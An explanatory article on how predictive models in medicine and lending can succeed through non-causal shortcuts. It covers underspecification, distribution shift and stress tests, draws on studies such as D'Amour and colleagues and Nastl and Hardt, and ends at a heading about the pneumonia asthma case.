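# Detecting when a deployed model succeeds for non-causal reasons before institutions rely on it

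## How a model can be right for reasons that will not last

A predictive model is a program that estimates something unknown, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or whether a borrower will repay, from facts already on record. Developers usually build one with machine learning. They collect past cases with known outcomes and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its estimates fit those outcomes. Nobody specifies which patterns the model should use, so it can use any pattern that improves the fit, including one that merely coincided with the outcome at the hospital or during the years the data came from. A model that relies on such patterns can be very accurate until the hospital buys new equipment or the economy turns. A hospital or lender therefore needs to find out why a model has been accurate before relying on it.

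The standard evidence for a model is a held-out test. Developers set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. This catches a model that has only memorised its training cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a pass as an assurance about average performance on future data from the same source. This assurance does not apply to data from other sources. A pass also does not show why the model performs well, because the held-out data often contain the same accidental patterns as the training data, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

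A non-causal feature is an input that predicts the outcome without helping to produce it. A shortcut is a non-causal feature that a model uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by how they behave, as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. Other researchers use the terms "spurious correlations" or "the Clever Hans effect", the latter named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by picking up signals unrelated to the sums.

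### A scanner that predicts illness

Suppose a hospital has chest scans of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. Staff use a portable scanner for patients who cannot leave their beds, who include 90 of the ill patients but only 90 of the 900 well ones. The rule "portable means ill" correctly classifies 90 ill patients and 810 well ones, so it is 90% accurate. The scans also contain a real sign of the disease, visible in 85 of the ill patients and 135 of the well ones. A rule based on that sign correctly classifies 85 ill patients and 765 well ones, so it is 85% accurate and scores lower than the scanner rule on a held-out test.

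Then the hospital buys more portable machines and uses them for half of all patients, ill and well alike. The scanner rule now flags 50 ill patients and 450 well ones.

| Rule | Scanner use | Accuracy | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner | As in the training data | 90% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Sign of disease | As in the training data | 85% | 39% | 0.85 |
| Portable scanner | Half of every group | 50% | 10% | 0.50 |
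| Sign of disease | Half of every group | 85% | 39% | 0.85 |

Positive predictive value is the share of a model's alerts that are correct. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random ill patient above a random well one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Both are more informative here than accuracy, because a rule that labels every patient well is also 90% accurate in this hospital but has an AUROC of 0.5.

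Another measure is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. A model trained on the original scans would assign a risk of 50% to patients with portable scans and about 1% to those scanned on the fixed machine. After the purchase, the true risk is 10% in both groups. The model would predict about 256 ill patients where there are 100, yet still underestimate the risk for everyone scanned on the fixed machine. AUROC cannot detect an error in the level of risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with a model for ovarian tumours whose AUROC is 0.91. Dividing all its risks by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but clinicians following the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk of cancer. They recommend a calibration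 plot alongside AUROC.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large general-purpose models to medical images. About a quarter (173) had a confirmed external validation, meaning a test on data from an institution that supplied no training data. Only 10 reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

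Real models seldom use a single clue, which makes the damage harder to spot. If the scanner and the sign of disease are independent among the ill and among the well, the most accurate rule on the original data flags a patient only when both are present. This rule is 96% accurate and finds about three-quarters of the ill. Once half of every group has a portable scan, the rule finds less than half of the ill, but its accuracy falls only to 88%, which might look like normal variation.

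### Two routes to the wrong feature

In the example as it stands, the shortcut scores better than the real sign, so training for accuracy will produce a model that uses the shortcut, however many times it is rerun. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural failure, because the model that scores best on the training data is not the one users want. Their example is a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so a model can get the best possible score on those photographs only by using it. In practice, though, the model would have to help before any doctor had marked the lesion.

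Collecting more scans from the same hospital would not help, because the same 90-to-85 advantage would appear in them. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

If the portable scanner had instead been used on 85 of the ill and 135 of the well, the same figures as for the sign of disease, both rules would be 85% accurate and no held-out test could separate them. Geirhos and colleagues created a simple version of this tie by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location, or a count of white pixels. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

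When several rules perform equally well, which one a model learns depends on details that nobody chose for their medical merit, such as the random numbers that start off training. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Google's experiments found it in working systems, where models that performed alike in testing behaved differently elsewhere. Some rules are still more likely to be learned than others. Delzer and Bender describe a tendency of neural networks to settle on whichever predictive feature is simplest to fit, and a label in the corner of a scan is simpler than a faint shadow on a lung.

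The two problems need different fixes. Under structural failure, a model that avoids the shortcut scores lower on the held-out test, so someone has to justify choosing an 85% model over a 90% one, or else change the data. Under underspecification, the better model scores just as well on that test, and developers only need a further test that can identify it. One option is a stress test, which uses inputs chosen or altered to show what a model relies on. Scanning some healthy patients on the portable machine would be enough.

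### A different mix, or a different meaning

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Two kinds of shift can reduce accuracy by the same amount but need different responses.

Suppose the hospital had taken over a ward of bedridden patients instead of buying machines. The portable scanner would then cover 500 of every 1,000 patients, and half of those 500 would be ill, the same share as before. The scanner rule would be right for 250 of them and for about 494 of the 500 on the fixed machine, so its accuracy would drop from 90% to 74%. Every risk the model learned would still be correct, because only the mix of cases would have changed. Spreading portable scanners across all patients, by contrast, caused a relationship change, in which the same inputs came to carry a different risk. The risk for patients with a portable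 scan fell from 50% to 10%.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to divide a drop in performance between the two. One of their examples is a model that predicts employment from census data. Trained on West Virginia, it was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method first identifies people common in both states, by training a second model to guess which state a person comes from and giving most weight to those it cannot place. It then splits the change in error into three steps:

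total change = (A_shared − A_old) + (B_shared − A_shared) + (B_new − B_shared)

Here A is the model's average error under the old relationship between inputs and outcome, B is its average error under the new one, and the subscript shows which mix of people is being averaged over. The outer terms measure the effect of changing the mix, and the middle term measures the effect of changing the relationship while the mix stays fixed. If the outer terms dominate, reweighting the old data or collecting more of the unfamiliar cases may be enough. If the middle term dominates, the old data may be of little use, and the developers may need fresh outcomes from Maryland or new inputs that explain the difference.

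Confusing the two leads to mistakes in both directions. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compared performance across five hospitals and found that the gap between a model's results at home and elsewhere largely reflected differences in patients. At one hospital, error grew gradually as patients became less like those in the training data and jumped only in the least similar tenth, so rejecting that model outright would have been hasty.

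*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives an example of a relationship change. It applied a model for predicting hospital readmission, taken from a well-resourced academic hospital, to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. Performance fell sharply for patients with many emergency visits. Patients of safety-net hospitals use emergency departments for different reasons, so the same number of visits meant something different there. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), relationship changes are prevalent in tabular data because the tables leave out variables that matter. Hospital records and loan applications are both tabular data.

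### Which links last

While its link to the outcome holds, a non-causal feature does no harm to a model's predictions and often improves them. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon, and neither affects the other. As long as the moon exists, a model could still predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night.

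Strictly speaking, even the "real sign" in the scanner example is non-causal, because the shadow on the lung is an effect of the illness. The sign stays reliable because the disease produces it regardless of where the hospital keeps its scanners.

Removing features that do not help cause the outcome can make a model less accurate, even in new settings. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), compared models using all available features with models restricted to causal ones on 16 tasks in areas including health, employment and education. The models using all features were more accurate on every task, both in the setting where they were trained and in new ones. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), re-examined three of the datasets and found that many of the supposedly causal features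 had the least stable links to the outcome, while the links for many non-causal features had barely changed. They then simulated an outcome that was linked to one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model with all the features performed better while the non-causal links stayed the same, but the causal-only model performed better when the researchers reversed those links.

These results conflict less than the titles suggest. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, causal features did better only under a strong shift. The disagreement is about how often such shifts occur in practice, and 16 datasets cannot establish that for a particular hospital.

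How long a link lasts can also depend on where the model learned it. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 intensive-care patients from one institution to predict death in hospital. Adding trends in measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure helped everywhere, and raised AUROC from 0.790 to 0.819 at 204 other hospitals. Adding the timing and frequency of the measurements, which partly reflect staff concern and local routine, raised AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876 among later patients at the home institution but brought no clear benefit at the other hospitals (0.819 to 0.818). When Pike trained on patients from many hospitals, however, the timing features improved predictions at the original institution too, even with the training set cut to the same 7,762 patients. Training on more varied data seems to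 have kept the useful part of the pattern and reduced the influence of local habits, though Pike offers this only as a possible explanation.

To judge whether a non-causal feature's link to the outcome will survive the intended use, someone must state what that use is and what might change. No pattern survives all conditions, yet Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that authors who wanted patterns to "generalize" rarely specified to which conditions. In the scanner example, the most useful fact is the hospital's purchasing plan, which is not in the training data.

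### Why the timing of the check matters

An institution relies on a model when its staff, workflow or capital depend on the model's output, so that the model's failure does harm or the model is hard to withdraw. Before that point, the model can be checked against an independent standard, because doctors or loan officers still make their own decisions. Afterwards that standard weakens. Suppose a hospital orders confirming tests only for patients whom the scanner rule flags. The rule missed 10 ill patients before the hospital bought the machines and misses 50 afterwards. The confirming tests reveal the extra false alarms, but all 50 missed patients are recorded as healthy until they come back sicker.

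People may also stop catching errors they are able to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and one in which erroneous advice misled even physicians with training in AI. Sánchez treats these results as signals from single or limited studies, which is fair because several took place in simulated reading sessions rather than on a ward.

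A model becomes harder to withdraw as an institution reorganises around it. In a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening that Sánchez describes, AI support cut the screen-reading workload by 44% while the number of cancers found rose. A clinic that reassigned those hours would have to find them again if the software later failed. A lender can switch a model off in a day, but it will still hold the loans it made using the model's scores.

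It is less clear whether staff also lose the skill to work unaided. Sánchez reports one before-and-after study in which doctors' unassisted detection of adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of colonoscopies to 22.4% after AI became routine. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after use of such a system. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) reports no significant change in their unaided detection of larger polyps. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures after the system was removed, so the trial could have missed a modest loss. A hospital planning for withdrawal should allow for a possible loss of skill as well as the near-certain loss of hours.

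## Google's experiments on models that test alike and behave differently

When two rules score equally well on a held-out test, training still produces only one of them, and which one is arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues, a group of 40 researchers mostly at Google, measured how much this matters in practice. Others had already described groups of equally accurate models, under names such as "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity". The Google group looked for them in systems meant for real use, including two medical imaging models. Research on underspecification largely starts from the group's 2020 paper.

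The definition begins with F, the collection of every model that a training procedure could return. Let R(f) be the average error of a model f on data from the training source. The near-equal models form a smaller set:

F* = {models f in F whose R(f) is close to the lowest achievable}

A held-out test checks that the finished model belongs to F*, but gives no information about which member it is.

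### Two epidemics with the same first weeks

The simplest example in the paper involves no neural network. A standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

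dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

In the first weeks almost everyone is still susceptible, so S is close to N and the equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Case counts from those weeks can therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β and D separately. For example, infections grow at a rate of 0.25 per day, doubling about every 2.8 days, both when β = 0.5 and D = 4 and when β = 0.35 and D = 10.

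The later course depends on the product R = βD (unrelated to the error R(f) above), which is the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R, because each case then infects exactly one more person. Dividing dI/dt by dS/dt and integrating from the start of the epidemic gives the share of the population infected at that moment:

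peak = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

| β | D (days) | Early growth per day | R | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.35 | 10 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 36% |

A health service would have to plan for very different numbers of hospital beds in the three rows, and no test on early case counts could show which row applies. D'Amour and colleagues simulated this problem with data generated from the equations, so the form of the model was exactly right. The pair of values they fitted depended on the starting guess for D. Two of their fits matched the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

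More precise early case counts would barely help, but doctors can measure how long patients stay infectious, and a result of about ten days would rule out the first two rows. According to D'Amour and colleagues, epidemiologists who advise governments constrain their models this way, using data on patients and on how often people meet.

### Retraining and stress tests

With two unknowns it is possible to write down every pair that fits. Nobody can do this for a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, so the Google group sampled F* instead:

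1. Train the same model several times on the same data, changing only something with no bearing on the task, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting values.
2. Confirm that the resulting models score almost the same on the held-out test.
3. Run all of them on stress tests designed for the intended use.
4. Measure how far their stress-test results spread.

The spread of stress-test scores matters more here than their average. Suppose ten retrained models all score 90% on the held-out test. If all ten fall to 80% on a stress test, the likely cause is a mismatch between the training data and the intended use, which is the structural route to failure. If their stress-test scores range from 70% to 88%, the training data allowed both good and bad solutions, and the developers can look for a way to get the good ones reliably.

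The researchers also checked whether the spread under stress was real. They compared it with the spread on the held-out test and looked at whether the held-out score predicted which models would do well under stress. If it did, the models had not really been tied on the held-out test. They also tested whether chance could explain the differences. Across ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions, for instance, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. Small groups produce noisy scores, so the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels many times to measure how much variation chance alone would produce. Chance could easily account for the variation in three of the four groups they tested. In the fourth, a medium-brown skin type with 798 images, chance would produce that much variation only about 3% of the time. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, which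 is sensible because one such result among four tests is weak evidence.

D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test, all of which would work in the hospital where use of a portable scanner predicted illness. One of them, the stratified test, scores the model separately within groups of cases. The scanner rule has an AUROC of 0.90 across all patients but 0.50 within each scanner group, because it flags everyone with a portable scan and no one else. The test needs only existing data and a record of which scanner staff used.

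A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. The tester might add noise to the images, collect new images with another instrument, or, in the scanner example, use scans from a month when half of every group had a portable scan. Because the result is an average, it can hide opposite changes in different patients.

A contrastive test works on one case at a time. The tester alters a detail that should make no difference, such as the "portable" label in the corner of a scan, and compares the model's output before and after. If the predicted risk changes, the model was using the label. The tester has to suspect the label first, and a diffuse shortcut such as image sharpness is harder to alter without changing anything else.

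### Results on medical models

The most detailed clinical experiment used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. An earlier team had built it from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition by measuring creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. Most patients have this done in the morning, along with many other tests. Staff who are worried about a patient may order extra creatinine measurements at other hours, usually with fewer other tests. The time of a measurement and the tests ordered with it can therefore indicate that staff are worried, regardless of the creatinine level.

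The researchers trained 15 models, using three variants of the network with five random seeds each. On the held-out test, the models scored between 34.59 and 36.61. The measure summarises positive predictive value across all alert thresholds, adjusted for how common the injury is. The stress test moved each patient's whole record to a different time of day, and a harsher version also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and scores varied more between models, especially in the harsher test.

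Two of the versions differed only in their random seed, yet one reacted far more strongly to the altered records. The alterations pushed the two models' risk scores across the alert threshold at mostly different times. A hospital could have installed either model on the same evidence, but the alerts it received would have depended on which one it chose.

Some of the fall in performance may have come from losing medically relevant information. As D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, kidney function varies over the day, and the removed tests carry some information about health. This does not as easily explain why two models trained from the same recipe differed, since both received the same altered records. In a preliminary follow-up, the team trained a model without the time stamps. It did just as well on the held-out test, so models did not need the time of day to score well there. The team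 did not test whether this model was also better at another hospital.

The second experiment concerned diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Google's model was trained on photographs taken in the United States and India. Ten versions, which differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, performed similarly on the four camera types in the training data. Their AUROC varied more on a fifth camera type that was absent from that data. The test set for the new camera was smaller (287 images against 3,712), which would widen the spread by itself, but the probability of such a difference arising by chance was still 0.7% in a statistical comparison that accounted for this.

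Two of the ten versions had nearly identical calibration on every familiar camera but clearly different calibration on the new one, a difference that did not appear in their AUROC. A clinic that refers patients above a fixed risk would send different numbers of people to a specialist depending on which version it received. Developers intend such models for places with few eye doctors, where clinics may well have a camera the developers never used.

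The third experiment, on polygenic risk scores, had by far the largest sample of models. These scores predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so many variants carry almost the same information, and researchers usually sort them into clusters and keep one from each. Which one they keep hardly affects the score's accuracy in the population they studied. It can affect accuracy in other populations, because the variant they kept may only be a neighbour of the one that affects the trait, and populations differ in which variants people tend to inherit together.

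D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large health database with mainly British participants, to build 1,000 genetic scores that predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different set of variants. All performed about equally on other British participants. Their performance varied much more on non-British participants, and the rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Scores whose variants were chosen with a standard selection tool did slightly better than those with randomly chosen variants on British participants, but no better on non-British participants. The scores were simple linear models, so the problem does not depend on the complexity of neural networks.

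The results outside medicine were similar. Fifty image classifiers trained from different seeds had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs (an average of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points), but their accuracy varied more on heavily pixelated ones (an average of 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points). Another experiment used 100 versions of a language model that did about equally well at judging whether sentences had similar meanings. Each version associated occupations with genders, and the correlation between those associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

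Equally accurate models can also disagree about individual cases. Pairs of those image classifiers gave different answers for 16% of ordinary photographs and for 51% of photographs from a collection showing everyday objects in unusual settings. In lending, two models that each classify 90% of applicants correctly could disagree about up to 20% of them if they never made mistakes on the same applicants, and the decision for those 20% would depend on which model the lender happened to train.

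### What retraining can miss

A handful of retrained models is a small sample of those a training procedure could produce. If one training run in twenty produces a model with a dangerous habit, ten runs have only a 40% chance of including one. Changing the seed is also about the smallest change a developer can make. Developers make many other choices for convenience, such as how many cases the network processes at once, and D'Amour and colleagues suspect that varying these would reveal a far larger set of models that test almost equally well. Large differences in behavior among retrained models are good evidence of underspecification, but finding only small differences provides limited reassurance.

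Retrained models can also agree because they all rely on the same shortcut. In the original scanner example, every training run would favour the scanner. If ten such models were tested at another hospital that also uses portable machines for its sickest patients, all ten would perform well and almost identically. The protocol can expose a shared shortcut only if one of the stress tests uses data on which the shortcut fails, and that test would expose it even with a single model.

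The method also requires retraining the model, which a hospital that buys a finished product can't do because it has neither the training data nor the code. The hospital can run stress tests on the copy it received, or ask the vendor how much the results vary across several retrained copies.

In a theoretical part of the paper, the Google group analysed simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. For any one of these networks, they could construct a small change to the inputs that roughly tripled its error while leaving the error of an equally accurate network almost unchanged. They conclude that a stress-test result applies to the particular trained model and not to the method that produced it. A vendor that retrains a product on new data would therefore need to repeat the stress tests, even if the held-out score has not changed.

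### Does a better held-out score carry over?

Despite these experiments, there is substantial evidence that held-out accuracy is often a useful guide to performance elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on their original test and on data from changed conditions, including new image collections, satellite pictures and photographs from wildlife cameras. Models that did better on the original test usually did better under the new conditions too, and the results fell close to a line. The pattern held across different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals.

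The Google results show both patterns. The 50 classifiers mentioned above averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs and 25.9% on objects in unusual settings. A larger model with much more preliminary training averaged 86.2% and 52.0%. Someone who chose the design with the higher score on ordinary photographs would also have chosen the one that did much better on unusual settings. Among the 50 copies of the smaller design, however, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.22, with a margin of error that included zero. Among 30 copies of the larger design, it was 0.47.

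A held-out score can thus help developers tell a strong method from a weak one but be little use for choosing among models that score nearly the same. Developers usually choose a method by comparing several, but leave the choice among near-equal models to the random seed.

Nastl and Hardt pose a harder challenge with their finding that models using all the features beat models using only the causal ones on all 16 tasks, even in new settings. They sorted each dataset's features by their likely relation to the outcome, with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as a consequence. They called obesity "arguably causal", since it promotes diabetes but insulin treatment can also add weight. They then trained about 42,000 models using different methods and selections of features.

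The strict causal selections often kept very few features, such as 5 of 7,491 for predicting death in hospital. On 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. Beating such a model shows only that a few causes are not enough to make a good prediction. The broader selections are a fairer comparison because they included the arguably causal features, which brought the total for hospital deaths to 1,445. These models did better than the strict ones but had no advantage over models that used every feature. On 15 of the 16 tasks, the broader models and the models using every feature lost about the same amount of accuracy in the new setting.

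Adding consequences of the outcome to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new setting in the five tasks that included them, although models using only the consequences sometimes failed badly there. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random selections of features per task to check whether their own sorting had caused the result. Almost none clearly beat the full set. The exceptions came from a task about predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Accuracy in the new setting rose when the models weren't given the skill the question tested, even though that skill is almost certainly a real cause of the outcome.

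*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports a similar result for intensive care. It presents a model restricted to direct causes and a proof that, under certain assumptions, this restriction gives the best performance under the worst possible shift. But the version with all variables did better in the study's own comparisons. A model that is best in the worst case can do worse than others when the actual shift is milder.

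Nastl and Hardt offer a simple reason why using all the available features might work. If two places differ only in their mix of cases, and the features relate to the outcome in the same way in both, then the best possible model for one place is also the best for the other, and removing shortcuts doesn't improve it.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

Researchers replying to Nastl and Hardt mostly accept their measurements but dispute what the datasets can show. Machlanski and colleagues re-examined the three datasets where the causal models had lost by the most. In the income data, the supposed causes with unstable links to income included place of birth and race. Either these features were not direct causes, or something unrecorded affected both them and income. Causal theory would not predict a stable link in either case, so the comparison did not test the theory under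 its own assumptions. Nastl and Hardt had themselves argued that datasets like these seldom meet those assumptions.

The simulation in the reply shows how large a shift has to be before dropping non-causal features pays off. The outcome y follows

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is a causal feature, r is a group of non-causal ones, a and b are fixed weights, and s sets the strength of the non-causal link. Machlanski and colleagues trained with s = 1 and tested with s = 1 and s = −1, but the formula also gives the values in between. Assume that the features are independent of one another with variance 1, that the squared weights in b add up to 1, and that the noise has variance 1. With plenty of training data, the mean squared error is then 1 + (1 − s)² for the model with all features and 1 + s² for the causal one.

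| Non-causal link in the new setting | Error with all features | Error with the causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (s = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Half as strong (s = 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gone (s = 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Reversed (s = −1) | 5 | 2 |

Here the non-causal link must lose more than half its strength before the causal model performs better. The model with all the features will do better on a dataset where most non-causal links weaken by a tenth or a third, even though its loss would be much larger if a link disappeared. The result of Nastl and Hardt's comparison therefore depended heavily on how large the changes in their 16 datasets were.

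Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, make a similar objection to the image and text benchmarks behind much of this research. They derived the conditions under which a change of setting reveals a model's dependence on a shortcut. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper from the same group, describes one such condition: the non-causal link must reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise. When that happens, accuracy in the original setting no longer has a strong positive relation to accuracy in other settings. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still had that relation. Researchers had been measuring resistance to shortcuts with benchmarks that contained few shifts that would make a shortcut fail.

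Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes models trained to detect a collapsed lung that had learned to look for the chest tube doctors insert to treat it. X-rays from a second hospital would be a poor test of such a model if they also included many treated patients, because the tubes would still be there. The model would appear to generalise well and could then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A better test would use X-rays taken before treatment.

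If researchers use the audit to keep only the benchmarks in which shortcuts fail, they can learn which models resist shortcuts but not how often shortcuts fail. The second question is closer to the one Nastl and Hardt asked. They leave it to supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where those methods succeed, and suggest trying to predict deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital, or hospital deaths across a change of records system. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend datasets that span a sudden change in the world, such as a pandemic.

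Averaging results over a new hospital's images can also hide a failure already present in the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell normal images from abnormal ones, then tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on images from the training sources and accuracy on the new images was 0.86. The researchers then used a computer to search for a large group of the new images on which this relation was reversed. It found 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total, with a correlation of −0.60, meaning that models that were more accurate on images from the training sources tended to be less accurate on this group.

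A search like this will tend to turn up the pattern being sought, so the controls are important. The researchers used one set of models to choose the images and a separate set to measure the correlation. Random groups of images still showed a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, which means the search had not simply collected the difficult ones. The selected group had nearly the same share of normal X-rays as the full set, but somewhat more patients with a certain class of abnormality in the lining of the lungs. These results suggest that the pattern is real, but its cause is less certain because the researchers inferred the shortcuts from the correlations and did not identify the features involved.

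Across seven datasets, the team found groups of images on which models that did better on average tended to do somewhat worse. The largest such groups with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up 6–75% of the new data. Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data, which is a much stronger claim than those correlations support. A correlation also doesn't measure how many diagnoses would change. The method is the useful part for a hospital, which could compare candidate models within groups such as patients with fluid around the lungs before accepting the one with the highest average.

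Poor data quality can produce the same reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can make a model's accuracy on data like its training data negatively correlated with its accuracy on other data. They prove this for a simple linear classifier and demonstrate it on synthetic and real datasets. Medical records and loan files contain plenty of noise and irrelevant features, so an institution should not assume that its own data will show the positive correlation that Miller and colleagues found in well-curated image collections.

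### Choosing among near-equal models

The kidney model without time stamps lost no accuracy on the held-out test, and D'Amour and colleagues argue that this should hold wherever underspecification is the main problem. That argument may cover removing one redundant clue, but Nastl and Hardt's results show that it doesn't extend to removing every feature that is not a cause. Their models became less accurate because the removed features held information that the remaining ones lacked.

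Averaging the predictions of many retrained models is a popular way to improve accuracy, but it may not solve this problem, because if most of the models rely on the scanner, the average will too. D'Amour and colleagues found that a carefully chosen single model could do better on stress tests than the averaged predictions.

More training data sometimes reduces a model's reliance on a shortcut. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) includes an experiment on pictures of handwritten digits in which colour acts as a shortcut. With 500 training images, ordinary training reached 69% accuracy in a setting where the colours had changed, compared with 82% for a model given only grey images, which couldn't use the shortcut. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90% and 93%. A method designed to ignore unstable features did only one to three percentage points better than ordinary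 training. But colour is a single, simple feature whose link to the digits shifts strongly. According to the same paper, subtle shifts spread over many features can be much harder to learn from, and shifts in hospital and lending data are probably closer to that kind.

Delzer and Bender compared five methods of repairing image models that had learned a shortcut. They tested the methods with few images and a very strong accidental pattern, conditions a small hospital might face. The most consistent method added altered copies of the training images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the diagnosis. Most of the others required someone to mark which images contained the shortcut, and automatic tools for doing this worked poorly when exceptions to the pattern were rare.

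Rare exceptions also made it hard to tell whether a repair had worked. Among the 1,000 patients in the scanner example, only 10 were ill and had a scan from the fixed machine. A held-out test on a fifth of the patients would include about two of those 10. Detecting both instead of one would raise a model's overall accuracy by half a percentage point, which is too small a difference to choose reliably between two models.

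## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Many stress tests depend on someone suspecting a shortcut. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh had a model made of rules that people could read, which allowed them to find a dangerous pattern they had not been looking for.

The project aimed to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients who could safely recover at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adult pneumonia patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The team gave eight kinds of model 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The models included a neural network, a set of if-then rules and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each input and adds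 up the results.

The main measure was the death rate among patients predicted to survive. Of the 30% of the 4,352 test patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other across the range the team examined. Confirming the differences from logistic regression would have required about 450,000 test patients on average, so the held-out test gave little reason to prefer any of the eight models.

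The neural network had a larger lead over logistic regression on a second dataset of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports an AUROC of 0.863 for the network and 0.774 for logistic regression. That gap overstates the accuracy lost by using a readable model, because logistic regression had scored 0.829 with half the training data, and the rule-based model scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the network.

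### How treatment hid the danger

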